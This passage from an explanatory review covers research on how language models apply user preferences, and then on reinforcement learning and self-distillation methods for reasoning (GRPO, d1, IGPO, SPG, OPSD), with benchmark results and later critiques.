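When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. Four models scored 6–38%, even when told to consider whether the preference applied. GPT-5 scored 12% on these questions but 82% when the preference should have determined the answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results don't show a clear trend, because the smallest model had the lowest score.

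Their proposed remedy infers the user's intention from the wording of the question. For each possible intention, a language model predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with what the user wrote. Someone who wanted energetic music, for example, would be unlikely to ask for help with sleeping. The method combines this comparison with an estimate of how plausible each intention is, given the user's preferences. On recorded failures from a commercial assistant, it handled 83% of individual preferences correctly, compared with 55% for the same kind of model without the method.

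Some preferences are relevant but still don't belong in the answer. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models leave out a user's preferences when they write to other people on the user's behalf. A taste for jokes, for example, may be out of place in a letter to a court. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes privacy examples, such as a hotel recommendation that should not mention the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. Zhao and colleagues noted in their ethics statement that better memory for preferences might raise privacy concerns, but PrefEval doesn't measure them.

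*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such mistakes. Across its tests, models attended much more to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Fine-tuning on PrefEval also made Mistral 7B attend more to the user's preference. The fine-tuning improved its results on PrefEval, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether it made the model more likely to bring up preferences where they don't belong.

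## Training language models to reason: d1 and self-distillation

Zhao's papers on reasoning train models on mathematics problems and puzzles. A program can check the final answers, so the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *d1* and two later papers use such rewards to train diffusion language models. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* trains autoregressive models and replaces the rewards with word-by-word feedback.

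### GRPO and the missing probability

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for this kind of problem. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

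For each token, GRPO tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage. ρ is the token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. If ε is 0.2, once the probability of a token in a right answer has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the training objective. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

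GRPO therefore has to compute how probable the model's answers are. This takes little work with an autoregressive model, because one pass through the model gives the probability of each word given the words before it. The probability of "the dog barked" is the probability of "the", times that of "dog" after "the", times that of "barked" after "the dog".

A masked diffusion language model learns differently. Its developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from none to all of them, and train the model to minimise

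−E [ (1/t) Σₖ log f(xₖ | xₜ) ], summed over the hidden tokens

Here t is the chance that each token is hidden, xₜ is the text with its blanks, and f is the probability the model gives to the correct token xₖ. To answer a question, the model starts with the question and a fixed number of blanks.

The model can fill five blanks one at a time in 120 different orders, and it may reach the same sentence by any of them. Calculating the sentence's exact probability would require accounting for every order, which is impractical for an answer of 256 tokens. The developers of LLaDA, an open diffusion language model, estimate the probability from 128 random maskings. That is too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs new estimates at every update.

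### The two stages of d1

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) proposed a single-pass estimate in *d1*, a NeurIPS spotlight paper. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion parameters, in two stages.

The first stage is fine-tuning on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with detailed solutions that include checks of intermediate results and backtracking from dead ends. Some tokens in the solutions are hidden, and the model learns to restore them.

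The second stage, diffu-GRPO, is GRPO with this estimate of an answer's probability:

log P(o | q) ≈ Σₖ log f(oₖ | q′, with the whole answer blank)

The model looks at the question and a completely blank answer. For each position k, the researchers read off the probability it gives to the token oₖ that it eventually wrote there, and add up the logarithms. (q′ is the question with some of its tokens hidden.)

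This is fast, but it ignores the links between words. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "New York" or "Los Angeles". With both places blank, it gives "New" and "Los" 50% each, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each. Multiplying these gives "New York" a probability of 25% rather than 50%, and the nonsensical "New Angeles" also gets 25%.

Hiding part of the question makes training more efficient. Each update hides a different random selection of the question's tokens, which makes the model less likely to overfit to one batch of answers. Researchers usually stop at about two updates per batch, but with this masking Zhao and colleagues could make 12 or 24, which saves a lot of time because generating new answers is slow. Hiding 10% or 30% of the question worked best. At 70%, performance dropped sharply after 3,000 training steps.

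### What d1 achieved

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with answers of up to 256 tokens. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems and MATH500 of high-school competition problems. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with three given numbers. The Sudoku grids are 4 by 4.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
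| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| diffu-GRPO only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both stages (d1) | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested each task at three answer lengths, for 12 comparisons in total. Fine-tuning alone beat the original model in only seven of them, while diffu-GRPO alone beat it in all 12. Adding fine-tuning before diffu-GRPO helped in 11.

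The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Zhao and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps for the models trained with diffu-GRPO and reported the best result, but they tested only the final checkpoint of the fine-tuned model. Their headline gain of 26.2 points on Countdown also comes from 512-token answers, the length at which the original model did worst. The gain is 21.5 points when each model is tested at its best length.

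The table's diffu-GRPO and d1 results also come from models trained separately for each task. When Zhao and colleagues trained one model on all four tasks, the full d1 recipe did almost as well, with 81.1% on GSM8K and 32.8% on Countdown. But diffu-GRPO without the fine-tuning stage scored 19.5% on Countdown, no better than the original model. Fine-tuning may therefore matter more for a general-purpose model than for the single-task models in the table.

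With a limit of 512 tokens, the fine-tuned models sometimes corrected their own mistakes. They probably learned to do this from the s1K solutions. Longer answers didn't help on every task, and on Sudoku every model did worse as the limit rose.

### Hints for questions the model always gets wrong

GRPO still learns nothing from a question when every answer is wrong, which happens often on hard problems. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models*, took advantage of the fact that a diffusion model can fill in text around words that are already there. Their method, IGPO, works like this:

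1. The model answers a question several times. If at least one answer is right, training continues as usual.
2. If all are wrong, the program cuts a correct solution into chunks and puts a random selection of them into the blank answer. It leaves out the final answer, so the model can't simply copy it.
3. The model fills in the blanks around these hints.
4. The program checks the new answers and swaps some of the correct ones in for wrong ones.

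If correct answers replace two of four wrong ones, the rewards change from 0, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 0, and the advantages are no longer zero. An autoregressive model can't use hints in this way because it generates each token using only the text before it.

The model did not write the hints, so training on them can conflict with its existing predictions. IGPO therefore limits training on hint tokens to those where the model was most uncertain. Partial hints also worked better than inserting the whole solution, presumably because the model still had to produce some of the reasoning itself.

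IGPO cut the number of all-wrong groups by about 60%. The full training recipe raised LLaDA's scores by 4.9 percentage points on GSM8K, 8.4 on MATH500 and 9.9 on AMC, a set of mathematics competition problems. That recipe also includes fine-tuning on solutions that a language model had rewritten to be shorter, so the inserted hints account for only part of the gain. IGPO needs full worked solutions, whereas ordinary GRPO needs only final answers.

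### Correcting the probability estimate

IGPO also uses d1's one-pass estimate. In *SPG*, Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), including Zhao, tried to fix the errors that such estimates cause.

Many rival methods use a lower bound, a number that the true log-probability can't fall below. This works for right answers, because raising the bound eventually forces the true value up, but not for wrong ones. If a wrong answer has a true log-probability of −10 and a lower bound of −14, training could push the bound down to −20 without making the answer any less likely.

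SPG uses a lower bound for answers with a positive advantage and an upper bound for those with a negative one. If the upper bound in this example falls from −7 to −12, the true value must be −12 or less. The upper bound is hard to estimate from a few samples, so Wang and colleagues mix the two bounds for wrong answers. They also hide tokens block by block during training, because LLaDA fills in its answers the same way.

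SPG outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion language models by 27.0 percentage points on Sudoku puzzles and 18.4 on Countdown puzzles. Its lead was much smaller in mathematics, at 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH500. Some of the methods it was compared with used a one-pass estimate like d1's. d1 showed that reinforcement learning could work on a large masked diffusion model, but its estimate was soon superseded.

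### Where diffusion language models stand

Diffusion language models are still uncommon. Their main attraction is speed, because they can fill in several tokens at once. Zhao, Liu and colleagues cited two commercial systems, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, as signs of this potential. They also described the open models LLaDA and Dream as competitive with autoregressive models of similar size.

d1 had the highest GSM8K score in one such comparison and the second-highest on MATH500. The comparison is rough, because the other models' scores came from a different paper and those models saw worked examples in their prompts.

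LLaDA generated text too slowly to train on long reasoning, so Zhao, Gupta and colleagues limited its answers to 256 tokens during reinforcement learning. In tests on much harder problems, the autoregressive models in Zhao's next project could write up to about 38,000 tokens per answer.

### A model that teaches itself

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao and colleagues used the same model for both roles, a method they call On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a correct solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it wrote itself. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper as a 2026 poster.

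One of their examples is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, which is 14. Suppose the student has written "6(2) + 2 =" and gives "14" a probability of 70% as the next token. The teacher's input includes the solution as well as the same unfinished answer, so it might give "14" a probability of 98%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.

The training minimises

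L = E [ (1/N) Σₙ D( p(· | x, y*, ŷ₁…ŷₙ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₙ₋₁) ) ]

x is the question, y* the correct solution and ŷ the student's answer, which has N tokens. D measures the difference between the teacher's probabilities (on the left) and the student's. The main experiments used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to the distance that GPO used for survey answers. The teacher never writes anything, and it stays fixed as the original model while the student changes.

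GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even if only one step was wrong. OPSD gives separate feedback on each token, even when every answer to a question is wrong. It needs only one answer per question, whereas the GRPO runs used eight.

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They tested the models on four sets of competition-level problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and AMO-Bench. The table shows the average percentage solved across the four sets, as reported in the paper's second version.

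| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |

OPSD improved on the original models by only 1.2 to 2.2 points, and it was within a point of GRPO at every model size. Zhao and colleagues say that it matches GRPO but doesn't significantly outperform it. Their main claim is that OPSD achieves these results more efficiently.

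### Changing figures and corrected code

The abstract of the first version said that OPSD was 4–8 times as token-efficient as GRPO. The second version said 8–12 times, and the third gives no number.

The 8–12 figure comes from a comparison on Qwen3-4B, in which OPSD answers were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO answers to 16,384. Both methods generated the same number of answers per update, so the saving comes from shorter answers. The figure leaves out the computing the teacher needs to read the solution and the student's answer. In another experiment, limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens gave clearly better results than the 1,024 used in this comparison.

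Another problem, disclosed in the second version, was that the teacher's prompt used Qwen3's format for reasoning at length, while the student's lacked the chat format. Zhao and colleagues called the mismatch unintentional, but said that the choice of prompt format could count as part of the method's design. In March 2026, they released code that fixed the chat format and a second bug, and re-ran the experiments. According to their update, OPSD's results improved, most noticeably for the 1.7B model. The scores in the table predate this correction, so they may understate OPSD's performance.

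The mismatch also makes the original results harder to interpret, because the student may have learned from the teacher's reasoning style as well as its access to the solution.

### Does seeing the solution help?

Later studies have cast doubt on the idea that OPSD works because the teacher has the solution. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), Shrestha and Tessier found that students improved even when the teacher didn't have the correct solution. On several benchmarks, giving the teacher the solution to a different problem worked better than giving it the correct one.

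*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports broader tests of OPSD and a similar method, SDPO, on mathematics, science, code and tool use. The gains often did not carry over to new problems. They came largely from overfitting or from bringing out reasoning habits the model already had. The tests covered Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 14B and OLMo-3-7B, from another family, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

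Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that OPSD with a solution worsened "thinking" models, which already reason at length before answering. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites relative losses of up to 17% for such models, although the same information helped models trained simply to follow instructions.

One possible explanation is that a teacher given the solution rarely needs to express uncertainty. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can make a model's mathematical reasoning shorter and less accurate because the model stops expressing uncertainty. A student that copies the teacher's confidence may stop checking doubtful steps, which it still needs to do because it isn't given the solution.

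A more basic objection is that OPSD is a biased way of getting more answers right. GRPO trains a model to increase the expected reward, but OPSD's formula contains no reward, so its ideal student matches the teacher whether or not that produces the most correct answers. *Le Critique* (2026) proposes giving the solution instead to a separate model that estimates how well an answer is going. Under certain conditions, this makes reinforcement learning less noisy without changing its goal. Self-distillation is more flexible in that its teacher can also use information available only after the answer is finished, such as a critique.

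### Extensions of OPSD

Some researchers have tried to make OPSD more reliable by reducing the teacher's influence. *β-OPSD* (2026) adds an adjustable penalty, β, for moving away from a reference model. The ideal student is then a blend of the reference model and the teacher, and ordinary OPSD is the case where β is 1. The method beat ordinary OPSD on mathematics, by an average of 5.74 points at the 1.7B size.

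Results were less encouraging in a replication, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), where β-OPSD did not consistently beat the original, untrained models. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct it scored 47.2, which was 1.3 points below the original model and 2.8 below ordinary OPSD. A variant can also beat ordinary OPSD without improving on the original model. On a thinking model, Purified OPSD scored 9.3 points above ordinary OPSD but 0.3 below the original, so ordinary OPSD must have lowered that model's score by 9.6 points.

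*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) proposes training the model on both the teacher's feedback and shorter versions of its own answers that pass a check. This partly addresses the objection about bias, because the training on shortened answers depends on whether an answer is right.

Luo, Chen and colleagues adapted OPSD to diffusion language models in *Learning from the Self-future* (2026), and another group's *dOPSD* (2026) followed a month later. In dOPSD, the student predicts the missing tokens when much of its answer is still blank, and the teacher predicts the same tokens from a later stage, when the model has filled in more of the answer. The teacher isn't given a reference solution, so its extra information comes from the model's own work, which may be wrong.
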